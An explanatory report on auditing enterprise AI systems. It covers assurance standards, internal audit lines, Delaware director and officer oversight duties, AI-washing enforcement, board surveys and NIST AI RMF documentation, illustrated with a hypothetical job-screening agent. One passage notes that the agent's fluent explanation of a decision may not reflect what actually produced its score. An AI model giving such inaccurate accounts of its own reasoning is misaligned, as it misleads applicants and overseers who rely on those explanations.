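# Auditing enterprise AI systems: what boards and executives are expected to verify

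## What is an AI audit, and who in a company checks what?

In an AI audit, someone independent of an AI system examines evidence about the system, or about how a company runs it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion that other people can use. An AI system includes the model, which is the trained software that turns inputs into outputs, along with the data, the surrounding software, the settings, and the people and procedures through which a company uses the model. Companies use such systems to screen job applicants, answer customers and take actions inside their own software. Their directors have legal duties of oversight but mostly hear about these systems from the managers in charge of them, so an audit gives directors a second source of information.

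Auditing comes from accounting and safety engineering, and the term does not yet have a settled meaning in AI. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, searched 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits that look at how the parts of an AI system fit together. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 proposed a way of auditing rather than applying an existing one. In aerospace, by contrast, external auditors follow a traceable process tied to a standard, and they test whole systems for system-level faults. Many so-called AI audits don't even have an independent auditor. Researchers also disagree about what an audit should cover. Some distinguish process audits, which look at how a company develops and oversees a system, from technology audits, which test the system itself. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for the technology kind.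 A board can use both, because a careful process can still produce a bad system, and a good test result doesn't show that anyone will repeat the test.

### An employer and its screening agent

A hypothetical employer receives more job applications than its recruiters can read, so it buys a screening agent from a software vendor. This software reads each application, scores it against the job description, and then invites the applicant to an interview, rejects them, or passes the application to a recruiter. The vendor rents the agent's language model from another company, and the agent sends every application to that company's servers for processing.

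The employer is the deployer, the company that uses the system. The vendor and the model company are both developers, because the vendor built the agent and the model company built the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, counts a company as a developer if it significantly extends what a model can do, for instance by giving it tools. An employer whose engineers connect the agent to other company software might therefore come closer to being a developer. Davis and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act leaves unclear how much modification creates new legal obligations.

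The employer's board would want someone to check four claims that management makes about the agent:

- We know where the company uses it.
- It works.
- It treats applicants fairly.
- Someone can stop it.

As they stand, an auditor could do very little with any of them.

### From a claim to a conclusion

Accountants have long experience in making such claims checkable. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2021), whose standards many countries have adopted, lists five elements of an assurance engagement, a category of work that includes audits. These are three separate parties, a suitable subject, suitable criteria, enough good evidence and a written report.

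An audit involves the auditor, the people responsible for what is being audited, and the people who will use the report. They may all belong to one company, as when a board wants a check on something its executives run, but the auditor cannot be responsible for what is being audited or be a user of the report. The auditor has to be independent, which means both being free of influences that could bias the conclusion and appearing to be free of them. A recruitment department's test of an AI agent it chose is therefore not an audit, even if the test is honest and well done.

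An audit's subject must be identifiable and open to consistent measurement. "The agent" could mean the language model, the vendor's software, or the whole hiring process, including the recruiters. The choice matters because faults often arise where the parts of a system meet. Davis and colleagues begin with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had updated the aircraft's control software without adequate review, and the pilots lacked training in countering its errors. Testing the software alone would not have revealed the gap in training. For AI, Davis and colleagues cite a 2025 count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI assessed the model and only 3% assessed the full system.

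Criteria are the benchmarks for judging the subject of an audit. The IAASB says they should be relevant, complete, neutral, understandable, and reliable enough that different auditors would get reasonably consistent results. A vague expectation such as "treats applicants fairly" does not qualify. A more precise criterion would set a minimum in advance for the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If the agent advances 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.8, which the auditor can compare with the minimum. Someone still has to choose the measure, and another defensible one may give a different answer. The IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases. A company can also use existing criteria, for example from the AI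 Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023.

Audit evidence must be sufficient in quantity and good in quality, and more evidence may not make up for poor quality. The IAASB says that, with exceptions, outside sources are more reliable than inside ones, documents more reliable than recollections, and what auditors observe themselves more reliable than what they hear about. If a company claims that someone can stop the agent, a manager's word that there is an off switch is weak evidence, and a written procedure is somewhat better. The auditor would do best to watch the person with the authority halt the agent on an ordinary working day. The decision log, the time-stamped record of the system's inputs, outputs, actions and human interventions, should then show that no application went through afterwards.

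### Reasonable and limited assurance

Assurance is the degree of confidence that an audit's conclusion gives its readers. For reasonable assurance, auditors do enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then state that, in their opinion, the company complied with the criteria in all material respects. For limited assurance, they do less work, accept a higher risk and word the conclusion in the negative, usually saying that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the company did not comply. A director skimming the two reports could easily miss the difference. Limited assurance also ranges from a little more than inconsequential to just short of reasonable, so readers need to see what the auditor did as well as the label.

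Even reasonable assurance is less than certainty, because auditors test samples, most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive, and controls (procedures or technical measures for preventing, detecting or correcting a specified failure) have limits. Under the IAASB's standards, an auditor who cannot get enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance for that reason. Criteria that are too vague for reasonable assurance are also too vague for limited assurance.

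### What resembles an audit

Brundage and colleagues distinguish audits from related activities. An evaluation measures or analyses a property of a model, system or organisation. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true. Assessment covers both, and an audit is an assessment in which a qualified party works systematically through evidence to give assurance.

Suppose the vendor runs the agent on 5,000 old applications and finds that it agrees with human recruiters nine times in ten. This is an evaluation, not an audit, because the vendor chose the applications, nobody set a pass mark beforehand, and nobody outside the vendor has checked the result. The number may still be right, and an auditor might use it as evidence.

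A certifying body first audits against set requirements and then issues a certificate. *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (2024) follows the international standard ISO/IEC 17000, which defines certification as attestation by a third party. The certificate's value to the employer depends on what the body examined. A certificate for the vendor's software doesn't cover how the employer's recruiters use it.

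In a consultancy review, the client and consultant agree on the scope, the work is generally for the client alone, and the consultant usually provides advice. The IAASB wants reports on such work to avoid the words "audit" and "assurance" where they could mislead readers. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, also distinguishes advice from assurance within companies. Its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) allow internal auditors to give reasonable or limited assurance. Internal auditors may also advise on the design of a new system, but that advice comes without assurance.

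### Who checks what

The IIA, in *The Three Lines Model*, starts from distance. Directors meet a few times a year, delegate the work to management, and cannot see most of it for themselves. The model, which the IIA released in 2020, divides the labour between those who run an activity, those who oversee its risks, and internal auditors who check both. The IIA replaced its position paper in July 2026 with a statement aimed chiefly at boards, which it summarises in its *Statements of Position*. The division itself has survived, as Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, confirms. For the screening agent it might look like this:

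| Who | What they do | To whom they report |
|---|---|---|
| First line: recruitment, and the IT staff who run the agent | Use the agent, own its risks, operate the controls | Senior management |
| Second line: risk, compliance and security specialists | Advise, monitor and challenge the first line | Senior management, and in some companies the board as well |
| Third line: internal audit | Tests the work of both and reports its conclusions | The board or its audit committee, with findings also going to management |
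| Audit committee | Oversees controls and audit work on the board's behalf | The full board |
| External auditor | Examines the company's financial statements | The audit committee |

A second-line compliance officer who monitors the agent is doing something close to auditing, but one who also sets its limits and policies is part of management, or, in the IIA's phrase, "in the kitchen making sausages". Likewise, if the chief audit executive takes on managing AI risk, someone else has to provide independent assurance on that work.

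The audit committee is a small group of directors. For companies listed in the United States, the SEC, the federal securities regulator, requires the committee's members to be independent and to select and oversee the outside accountant. That accountant must report directly to the committee, according to FindLaw's *SEC Proposes Rules Requiring Listing Standards for Audit Committee Independence and Powers*, a summary of the 2003 proposal. This keeps executives from controlling the person who examines their figures. However, a clean opinion on the accounts does not cover whether the screening agent treats applicants fairly. The board could commission a separate engagement on that, and the IAASB lists a software package's fitness for purpose among possible subjects.

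Companies are usually less organised than the table suggests. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals on whether these functions coordinate their work and reporting. Only 9% described a mature effort, and 60% of organisations had not started or were at an early stage. A board may therefore receive several partial reports on one agent that nobody has combined.

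### Transparency, explainability and accountability

Transparency concerns what a company discloses, explainability concerns why a system produced a particular output, and accountability concerns who answers for that output. People often confuse the three, but a company can have one without the others. The vendor might be transparent and publish its test results and a long description of the agent, but these may not explain to a rejected applicant why she lost out to someone with a similar record. The agent can generate a fluent reason when asked, but that reason is another output of the model and may not match what produced the score.

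A system is opaque when nobody can trace its outputs to reasons a person can read and check. It may be opaque because of its design, as with large language models, or because its owner withholds access. More disclosure only partly helps, since Brundage and colleagues argue that many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

Without waiting for any of this, the employer can name an executive who answers for the agent's decisions and has the authority to switch it off, even if that executive could never say why the agent preferred one applicant. Companies often fail to do so. Walker and Fallon Smith, writing for the accountancy body ACCA in March 2026, describe larger organisations in which IT calls a fault a data problem, the data team disowns it, and the leadership hands it back to IT. They also cite a 2024 survey of British financial firms by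 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, in which 75% used AI and 46% only partially understood the systems they had deployed. The figures are two years old and don't show whether anyone was responsible for those systems, but a firm that only partially understands its systems would struggle to answer for them in any detail.

### Why AI strains ordinary audit

The accountants' method works well for a payroll program because, unlike the screening agent, the program follows rules written in a specification, gives the same payslip for the same input, and can be checked by recalculating a sample by hand.

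Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same application may pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday. A single trial proves little, so the auditor has to submit the application many times and report the pass rate with a margin of error. If the agent passes it in 70 of 100 runs, the true rate probably lies between about 61% and 79%. Auditors can still measure the agent consistently, but instead of reporting that it "passes qualified applicants", they have to state how often it does.

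The agent's preference for one applicant over another comes from the model's training on a large amount of text, not from a rule that somebody wrote down. An auditor therefore has no full specification to check the behaviour against, and can report only how the agent acted in the cases tested. Deciding whether those cases resemble next month's applicants is probably the hardest judgement in the audit.

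Auditors of any process limit their conclusion to the period they examined, and the IAASB says explicitly that they offer none about whether the process will keep working. This limit matters little for payroll software, but Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model, the software around it changes and people use it differently. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when any of them fails. For the employer, a conclusion might hold only for a named model version, certain settings and the kinds of job in the test.

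Finally, other companies hold much of the evidence. The employer has its own decision log, but the vendor holds the agent's instructions, and the model company holds the training records and the model's internals. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on a leading model is fully credible only if someone has audited that model too. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI systems, and so have an interest in the answer, but the reasoning is hard to fault. Similarly, under the IAASB's rule, if a party to the engagement withholds evidence that the auditor needs, the auditor must qualify the conclusion or decline to give one.

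Dependence on a supplier also complicates the claim that someone can stop the agent, because the supplier can stop it too. Davis and colleagues report that Belo, an Argentine financial technology start-up, lost access without warning to Claude, the model made by the US company Anthropic. The cut-off disrupted service for more than 60 accounts, and Belo's only recourse was a Google Form.

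## What are directors and executives expected to verify, and who expects it?

Few laws specify which facts about an AI system a board must check. Directors and executives of a US company have two general duties, whatever technology it uses. They must make a good-faith effort to oversee its main legal and safety risks, and they must not mislead its investors. Investors, proxy advisers, regulators and directors' associations have added long lists of requests about AI. A director who ignores these requests may lose votes or reputation, but doesn't break the law. Articles written for boards often don't clearly separate the requests from the legal duties, and many come from law firms and consultancies that sell help with AI governance.

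### The Delaware oversight duty

Most large US public companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts largely decide what American directors owe their shareholders. The oversight duty is named after the Delaware Court of Chancery's 1996 decision in *In re Caremark Intern. Inc. Derivative Litigation*. Caremark, a health-care company, had pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements, and shareholders wanted its directors to cover the loss. The court approved a modest settlement, but the case matters more because the court said directors must try to make sure the company has a system for bringing important information to them.

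Later courts turned this into a test, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments*. Directors are liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system or controls for a key compliance risk, or if they set up a system and then consciously failed to monitor it.

Either way, the plaintiff has to show bad faith. A director who misses a warning by reading the board papers carelessly has not breached the duty, but one who sees the warning, knows it calls for action and does nothing may have. The distinction matters because Delaware companies can, and usually do, adopt a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, but no clause can free them from paying damages for bad faith.

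The procedure makes such a claim even harder to pursue. The claim belongs to the company, so a shareholder must sue on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit, and must normally ask the board to bring the case first. To skip that step, the shareholder must set out specific facts showing that at least half the directors could not judge the request impartially, usually because they face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. The shareholder must do this before they can question witnesses or demand emails.

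Shareholders therefore get their facts mostly from records they can ask the company to hand over. Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery Sustains Caremark Claims in Shareholder Derivative Action* describes a case against the directors and officers of Regions, a US bank. The plaintiff asked for records in October 2022, received nearly 20,000 pages and sued in December 2023. Regions had already settled with the federal consumer-finance regulator, paying a $50 million penalty and about $141 million to customers. The court let the claims go ahead. Since 2025, Delaware law has limited most such requests to formal records such as minutes and board papers, so those records now matter even more.

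### How the courts have applied it

In 2015, listeria in ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. A shareholder sued, and in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. The complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no procedure requiring managers to report on it. The court called food safety "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream, and held that managers' routine compliance with food regulations did not amount to board oversight.

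The ruling made it easier for oversight claims to survive an early motion to dismiss, as Bloomberg Government's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) explains, but a claim that survives is still far from winning. The Blue Bell case reached trial only in February 2026, the first Caremark claim to do so in the thirty years since the original decision. When the trial ended in March, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) still described a win for the directors as highly probable, although their testimony about the company's reporting system had surprised the court.

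The same judge, Morgan Zurn, has ruled on Boeing's board twice, which makes the company close to a natural experiment. In 2021, after the two 737 MAX crashes, she let claims against the directors proceed. On the facts alleged, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety at the time of the crashes, and directors heard about safety when managers chose to raise it. The case ended in one of the largest settlements of its kind. After the crashes but before the ruling, Boeing overhauled its oversight of aircraft safety and its board created an aerospace safety committee, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026).

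Shareholders sued again after a door plug came off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet in January 2024, and Zurn dismissed the case on 13 August 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, by Nelles, Traps and colleagues, describes the case in detail, but their law firm represents Boeing and the other defendants. Boeing's records showed that the board received extensive reports on safety and manufacturing, including what management had done about each problem. The plaintiffs argued that the number of reports was itself a warning. Zurn agreed with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", and treated most of the reports as signs of a working system. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), a red flag counts only if directors consciously ignored it and it closely relates to the harm that followed.

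Neither Boeing ruling depended on whether the aircraft were safe. The reformed board had a committee and received reports, but a piece of the fuselage still came off in flight. A board can likewise meet its legal duty on AI while knowing little about how the company's systems behave, so legal compliance is a poor guide to how much a board should verify.

The second ruling should also reassure directors who fear that asking for more reports will create evidence against them, provided they act on the reports. Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the same court let claims proceed against certain directors and officers of eXp World Holdings, a property brokerage, over their alleged failure to respond to clear signs of sexual misconduct. A token compliance system may not protect directors either.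 In a 2023 case against Walmart's directors and officers, the budget, database capacity and timetable for compliance all appeared obviously insufficient, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Chancery Rejects Dismissal of Caremark Claims Against Walmart's Officers and Directors* (2023).

### Executives owe the duty too

Executives usually learn about an AI fault long before directors do. In January 2023 the Court of Chancery held that corporate officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. The case concerned sexual harassment at McDonald's, and the officer sued was the company's global head of human resources. Officers must gather information in their own areas and report serious warnings to the chief executive or the board. The court later dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors, who had responded to the problem once they knew of it.

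A 2025 ruling on Teligent, a drug company, shows the limits of an officer's area of responsibility. The court let most of the claims about compliance with federal drug rules proceed but dismissed the one against the chief financial officer, according to Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*. By this reasoning, if the head of recruitment at the employer with the screening agent learned that the agent rejects nearly every applicant over fifty and told nobody, that executive would be in more legal danger than a director who never heard about it.

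### When does AI count as mission-critical?

As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, 2026). The closest case is a derivative suit that a shareholder filed in a federal court in California on 24 April 2026 against Adobe's chief executive and 13 other current and former directors and officers. It followed several lawsuits accusing Adobe of infringing copyrights. The complaint links the company's AI strategy to a fall of more than 25% in its share price and to the chief executive's departure (The D&O Diary, *AI Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow On D&O Lawsuit*, 2026). No court had ruled on these allegations when the article appeared.

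In the meantime, lawyers have to reason from the older cases. Bafus, Bell and Grasso write in *AI in the Boardroom* that directors must implement and monitor AI governance, particularly when AI is a mission-critical risk to the business. This leaves open when AI counts as mission-critical. Courts have applied the term to food safety at a food company, aircraft safety at an aircraft maker and drug regulation at a drug company. In each case, a failure could kill people or break a law central to the business. Delaware courts also separate legal compliance from business risk, and give directors wide freedom over business risk.

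How a company uses a system probably matters more than the fact that it contains AI. A company whose software drives cars or reads medical scans would struggle to argue that the software's errors are a side issue. A staffing agency that uses a screening agent for every placement has a similar problem, because selecting people is its whole business and discrimination law governs how it does so. A manufacturer that hires forty people a year with the same agent is much less exposed under Caremark, although a rejected applicant could still sue it for discrimination. If a customer-service chatbot fails to save the money that management promised, the loss is an ordinary business risk. Courts may draw these lines differently once they hear a case.

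Canada's federal corporations statute requires directors to use the care, diligence and skill of a reasonably prudent person, so carelessness can breach the duty, though Canadian courts also defer to reasonable business decisions. The country's audit regulator, CPAB, has published expectations about AI that are not legal duties. Its *2026 Audit Committee Insights Part 1* (2026) says that management should clearly explain to the board how the organisation uses AI, including in financial controls and estimates, and whether the company has disclosed that use properly. It adds that most companies will get AI from outside suppliers and so come to rely on a small number of them.

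### False statements about AI to investors

The other binding duty comes from federal securities law, which prohibits companies and their executives from making false or misleading statements about facts that matter to investors. This covers statements about AI without any special provision. In a private suit for securities fraud, investors generally have to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, that they relied on it, and that it caused their loss.

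The SEC's early cases concerned "AI washing", which means exaggerating what a company's AI does or claiming to have AI when it has none. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle such charges. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company. Presto had said that its drive-through product removed the need for people to take orders, when most orders still needed a person to step in. Three months later the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. The authorities alleged that contractors did this by hand.

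No one needed to understand a neural network to check the companies' claims in these cases. A director at Presto, for example, could have asked what share of orders went through without human help and compared the answer with the company's announcements.

A Delaware court has since moved in the same direction. In a 2026 fraud case, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick refused to treat false claims about AI as harmless sales talk, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026). A company that presents its AI as a working product to attract investment may be liable for fraud if the product does not work as described. The SEC, meanwhile, is moving towards lighter regulation. In March 2026, the Center for Audit Quality's *Audit Committee Insights* (2026) forecast that the agency would reduce companies' disclosure burden and litigation risk, although the forecast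 was not specific to AI. False statements would still be unlawful, but investors would have fewer statements to check, so the ones companies volunteer would matter more.

Investors who sue over disclosures also face obstacles. After the door plug failure, investors sued Boeing in federal court over what it had told the market. In August 2026, an appeals court reversed the order that had let them sue as a group, because they lacked a sound way to calculate their losses, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*.

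### What investors and directors' bodies ask for

Proxy advisers recommend how large investors should vote at shareholder meetings, including whether to re-elect directors. At a briefing reported in Corporate Board Member's *The Board's New AI Mandate*, Dominique Shelton Leipzig, who runs an AI governance consultancy, said that BlackRock, Allianz and the proxy adviser Glass Lewis had updated their guidelines on AI, and that ISS, another proxy adviser, was close to doing the same. She said that by the 2026 shareholder meeting season, they would expect boards to show that they understand AI and to describe their training and oversight in the documents sent to shareholders. Boards that fell short could face recommendations to vote against their directors.

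That account is second-hand and comes from someone with a service to sell, so it may overstate the threat. Under its 2025 US voting guidelines, Glass Lewis will generally not base recommendations on AI oversight unless a material incident has occurred. If poor oversight has materially harmed shareholders, it may recommend voting against the directors responsible. For most boards, the practical risk therefore comes after a failure, when investors review what the board did beforehand.

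The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), the main US membership body for directors, makes the most specific requests. Its guidance, *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025), advises boards to ask management for a map of the AI tools in use, the data each can access and the controls on it. It also recommends named leaders for AI, a route for escalating problems and AI duties written into committee charters. It warns against "circular governance", in which the people under oversight decide what the overseers get to see.

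Other advice overlaps heavily with this. WilmerHale's *Board Oversight And Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a playbook for boards from the non-profit EqualAI. The playbook starts with an assessment of AI use across the company and recommends risk procedures in line with recognised frameworks, of which the NIST AI RMF is the best known. In *Your Q3 audit committee guide* (2026), PwC tells audit committees to find out where the company uses AI, how it governs the riskier uses and the critical suppliers, and whether documentation and human review are keeping pace. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence provides for a board committee at the companies that build the leading models. In *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, Smith, Link and colleagues (2026) urge boards to oversee AI more actively.

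Advisers disagree more about who on the board should oversee AI. Many boards assign technology oversight to the audit committee. At the same briefing as Shelton Leipzig, the director Roosevelt Giles argued that this committee is already overloaded and that adding AI and cybersecurity makes an oversight failure more likely. He would set up a separate technology committee. The NACD guidance treats that as an option but gives each existing committee a share of AI oversight. A company with only a few AI systems probably doesn't need another committee, but it does need to know which committee will be told about a serious fault.

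### Seven matters for the board

These requests and the court cases together cover seven matters. The table applies them to the employer's screening agent, but the same questions suit most AI systems.

| What to verify | Who supplies the evidence | What a weak answer looks like |
|---|---|---|
| **Inventory:** every AI system in use, including AI features switched on inside existing software, and the data each can reach | IT and procurement, with internal audit searching for omissions | A list of approved purchases, with no search for tools that staff adopted on their own |
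| **Accountable owner:** one executive who answers for the agent and can stop it | The chief executive, with the owner's written acceptance | "The AI steering group owns it" |
| **Risk limits:** the error rate, impact ratio and cost at which someone must act | The risk function proposes them, and recruitment reports any breach | "We have a low appetite for AI risk", with no number and no action attached |
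| **Test results:** how the current version performs on the company's own kinds of job | The owner and the vendor, with a check by internal audit or an outside tester | One accuracy figure from the vendor's brochure, for an earlier version |
| **Incidents:** faults, complaints, overrides and what the company did about them | Recruitment, legal and the decision log | "There were none", with no definition of an incident |
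| **Supplier dependence:** who stands behind the vendor, and what happens if any of them stops service | Procurement and IT, with the vendor's contract and a trial of the fallback | A contract summary that omits the company supplying the model |
| **Truth of public claims:** whether statements to investors and customers match the evidence | Legal and investor relations, with the owner's test results | "Marketing approved it" |

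The inventory comes first because the other six depend on it. Sandlin and colleagues consider it a red flag when employees adopt AI tools without approval ("shadow AI") or when a supplier activates AI features without review. They suggest that boards track how many unapproved tools each search finds. A drop in that number is a good sign only if the searches were equally thorough.

Risk limits are useful only if someone can enforce them quickly. Most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause their use of AI if its cost exceeded approved limits, according to Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026). The survey question was about cost, and companies may act faster when a system causes harm. But if the employer's agent handles 200 applications a day, a five-day delay in pausing it would allow 1,000 more decisions.

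One indicator of supplier dependence in the NACD guidance is the share of AI spending that goes to a company's top three vendors. This can understate the dependence. A company that splits its spending equally among ten vendors would look safe, at 30%, even if all ten rent their model from the same provider. The board should therefore also ask who supplies the vendors.

The Boeing cases bear on how a board should receive this information. Debevoise advises boards to assign clear responsibility for mission-critical risks, keep escalation and repair procedures working, and record at the time how directors dealt with each reported risk. Directors would struggle to find the metric that matters in a monthly pack of 200 unranked AI metrics, though the pack might help in court. A better report would show which limits the system had exceeded, who decided what to do, and whether the repair worked.

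### What boards actually do

Boards discuss AI much more than they check it. In the NACD's 2025 survey of public company boards, which had 211 respondents, more than 62% said their boards set aside agenda time for AI. Only 21% said they had carried out an exercise to find where their companies were using it, and about a quarter had written AI oversight into committee charters. The respondents probably weren't a random sample of directors, but even if they were, the 21% would have a margin of error of five or six points either way, which is far too small to explain the gap between discussing AI and checking it.

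More recent figures suggest that oversight is still immature. Deloitte's *Audit Committee Practices Report, 5th edition*, produced with the Center for Audit Quality and released in September 2026, draws on responses from nearly 250 audit committee members and chairs. Of these, 82% described their oversight of AI governance as emerging or limited, although it was among their top three priorities. The Center represents firms that audit public companies, and Deloitte sells audit and advisory services, so both gain if boards feel unprepared. But the respondents were rating themselves, and people seldom exaggerate their own weaknesses to please a sponsor. In a separate survey by the Center, 57% of audit partners also named AI governance as a top challenge for audit committees, ahead of cybersecurity at 51%, according to Corporate Board Member's *What Audit Partners Are Seeing On AI* (2026).

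Formal policies are also less common than discussion. In a survey published in September 2025 by Diligent, which sells software to boards, 22% of public company directors said their boards had adopted formal policies on AI governance or oversight, and another 60% had discussed the matter or planned to. Bloomberg Government's *AI Risk, Return High Among Corporate Board Priorities* (2026) reports these figures but not the sample size. *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (March 2026), by the consultancy Protiviti, found that companies whose boards regularly discuss AI reported higher returns from it. The cause could run the other way, since boards may prefer to discuss projects that are going well.

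These surveys asked different people different questions, so their results don't show a trend. None of them tested whether what management told the board was true. A director who reports that the company has an inventory may have seen a complete one or only a partial list on a slide.

### Do directors know enough to do this?

One objection to expecting directors to verify AI systems is that most could not recognise a bad model test. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), which covered about 600 directors of US public companies, 71% said their boards needed stronger AI skills to oversee more effectively. Yet boards seem unlikely to solve this through recruitment, since only 27% of directors considered specialised expertise, such as in AI or cybersecurity, very important when choosing a new director, while 81% said so of fit with the board's culture.

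The usual reply is that directors oversee a process and do not test models. Audit committee members don't recalculate the accounts either. They check that someone competent and independent has done so, ask about the difficult judgements and follow up on what the auditor found. Delaware law supports this division of work. It lets directors rely in good faith on officers and on experts chosen with reasonable care, and it "does not demand omniscience", a phrase the 2026 Boeing opinion quotes from an earlier case. Checking five of the seven matters in the table takes persistence more than technical knowledge. For example, any director can ask executives who is able to stop the agent and check whether their answers agree.

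Risk limits and test results are harder to check, because somebody has to judge whether an impact ratio of 0.8 is the right minimum and whether the test cases resemble next month's applicants. If the only person able to judge is the executive who bought the agent, the board has the circular governance that the NACD guidance warns about, however good its procedures look. Sandlin and colleagues want every director to have at least a basic knowledge of AI, and say that a board cannot leave the subject to one expert member. Giles suggests adding non-voting advisers to the board for 24 months at a time. Such an adviser could read the test report before the meeting and tell directors which of management's answers to question further, provided that the board, not management, chose the adviser.

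## What does the NIST AI Risk Management Framework ask an organisation to document?

Advice to boards often refers to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), voluntary guidance that Congress called for in a 2020 law. It is meant for organisations of every size and industry, whether they build AI systems or only use them. Its core is 72 short statements of what a well-run organisation would have in place, and about half of them explicitly call for something in writing. None of them sets a pass mark, so an employer that followed every one would still have to decide how many good applicants its screening agent may wrongly reject.

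### Functions, categories and subcategories

NIST's *AI RMF Core*, the central part of the framework, has four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Each function divides into numbered categories, and each category into subcategories, which are the 72 statements. For example, GOVERN 1 covers policies and procedures, and GOVERN 1.6, one of its seven subcategories, calls for a way to keep an inventory of AI systems. The Playbook, a companion document that is also voluntary, suggests actions for each subcategory and questions to answer in the documentation. For the inventory, it suggests including incident response plans and the names of people to contact.

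| Function | Subject | Categories | Subcategories | Subcategories that explicitly ask for documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, roles and culture across the organisation | 6 | 19 | 3 |
| Map | A system's purpose, setting and possible effects | 5 | 18 | 15 |
| Measure | Tests and monitoring | 4 | 22 | 15 |
| Manage | Decisions about risks, including shutting a system down | 4 | 13 | 4 |
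| Total | | 19 | 72 | 37 |

Govern applies to the whole organisation, while an organisation can apply Map, Measure and Manage to one system at a time. An organisation with thirty AI systems might therefore keep one set of records for Govern and up to thirty sets for the other functions. NIST expects most users to start with Govern and then move to Map, which should tell them enough to decide whether to use the system at all. They then measure and manage the risks, and return to earlier steps as the system or its setting changes. Organisations may follow a different order and select only some of the subcategories.

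The last column of the table counts the subcategories that explicitly call for documentation. Govern has only three, although it covers the matters boards care about most. Its subcategories on the inventory and on executive responsibility describe outcomes, such as leaders taking responsibility for decisions about AI risk, without specifying how to prove them. An auditor can't do much with an outcome nobody has recorded, so a company that wants a successful audit will have to document more than the subcategories literally require.

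### Accountability

The company uses the inventory in GOVERN 1.6 to identify which systems need the remaining records. GOVERN 2.1 calls for roles, responsibilities and lines of communication to be documented and clear to people throughout the organisation. GOVERN 2.3 makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI, so a company can't leave those decisions to the data team. Under GOVERN 3.2, the company defines who does what when people and AI systems work together. For the screening agent, that means stating which applications the agent may reject on its own and which a recruiter must read.

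GOVERN 1.5 covers regular reviews, including how often they take place, and GOVERN 1.7 covers retiring a system safely. If the employer retires the agent, it might still need the agent's decision log when a rejected applicant complains a year later.

GOVERN 6.1 calls for policies on the risks that come with other companies' software and data, including infringement of their intellectual property. GOVERN 6.2 adds contingency plans for failures in high-risk outside systems. The company decides which systems are high-risk, so an employer that classifies its AI agent as a "productivity tool" has no reason under GOVERN 6.2 to plan for the model provider cutting off access.

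No subcategory assigns a duty to a board of directors. NIST mentions only in an explanatory sentence that "governing authorities" can set an organisation's overall policies and risk tolerance. A board therefore has to define its own role, for instance by requiring that certain GOVERN 2.3 decisions come to a committee.

### Data and context

Under MAP 1.1, the organisation documents what the system is for, the laws that apply, the setting, the users and the assumptions behind these entries. Under MAP 3.3, it specifies the system's scope. Every later test depends on this information. If the employer records the agent's purpose as "recruitment", almost any use will fit. But if it writes "first review of applications for warehouse and call-centre jobs in the United States", an auditor who finds a manager using the agent to choose people for promotion can see that nobody assessed that use.

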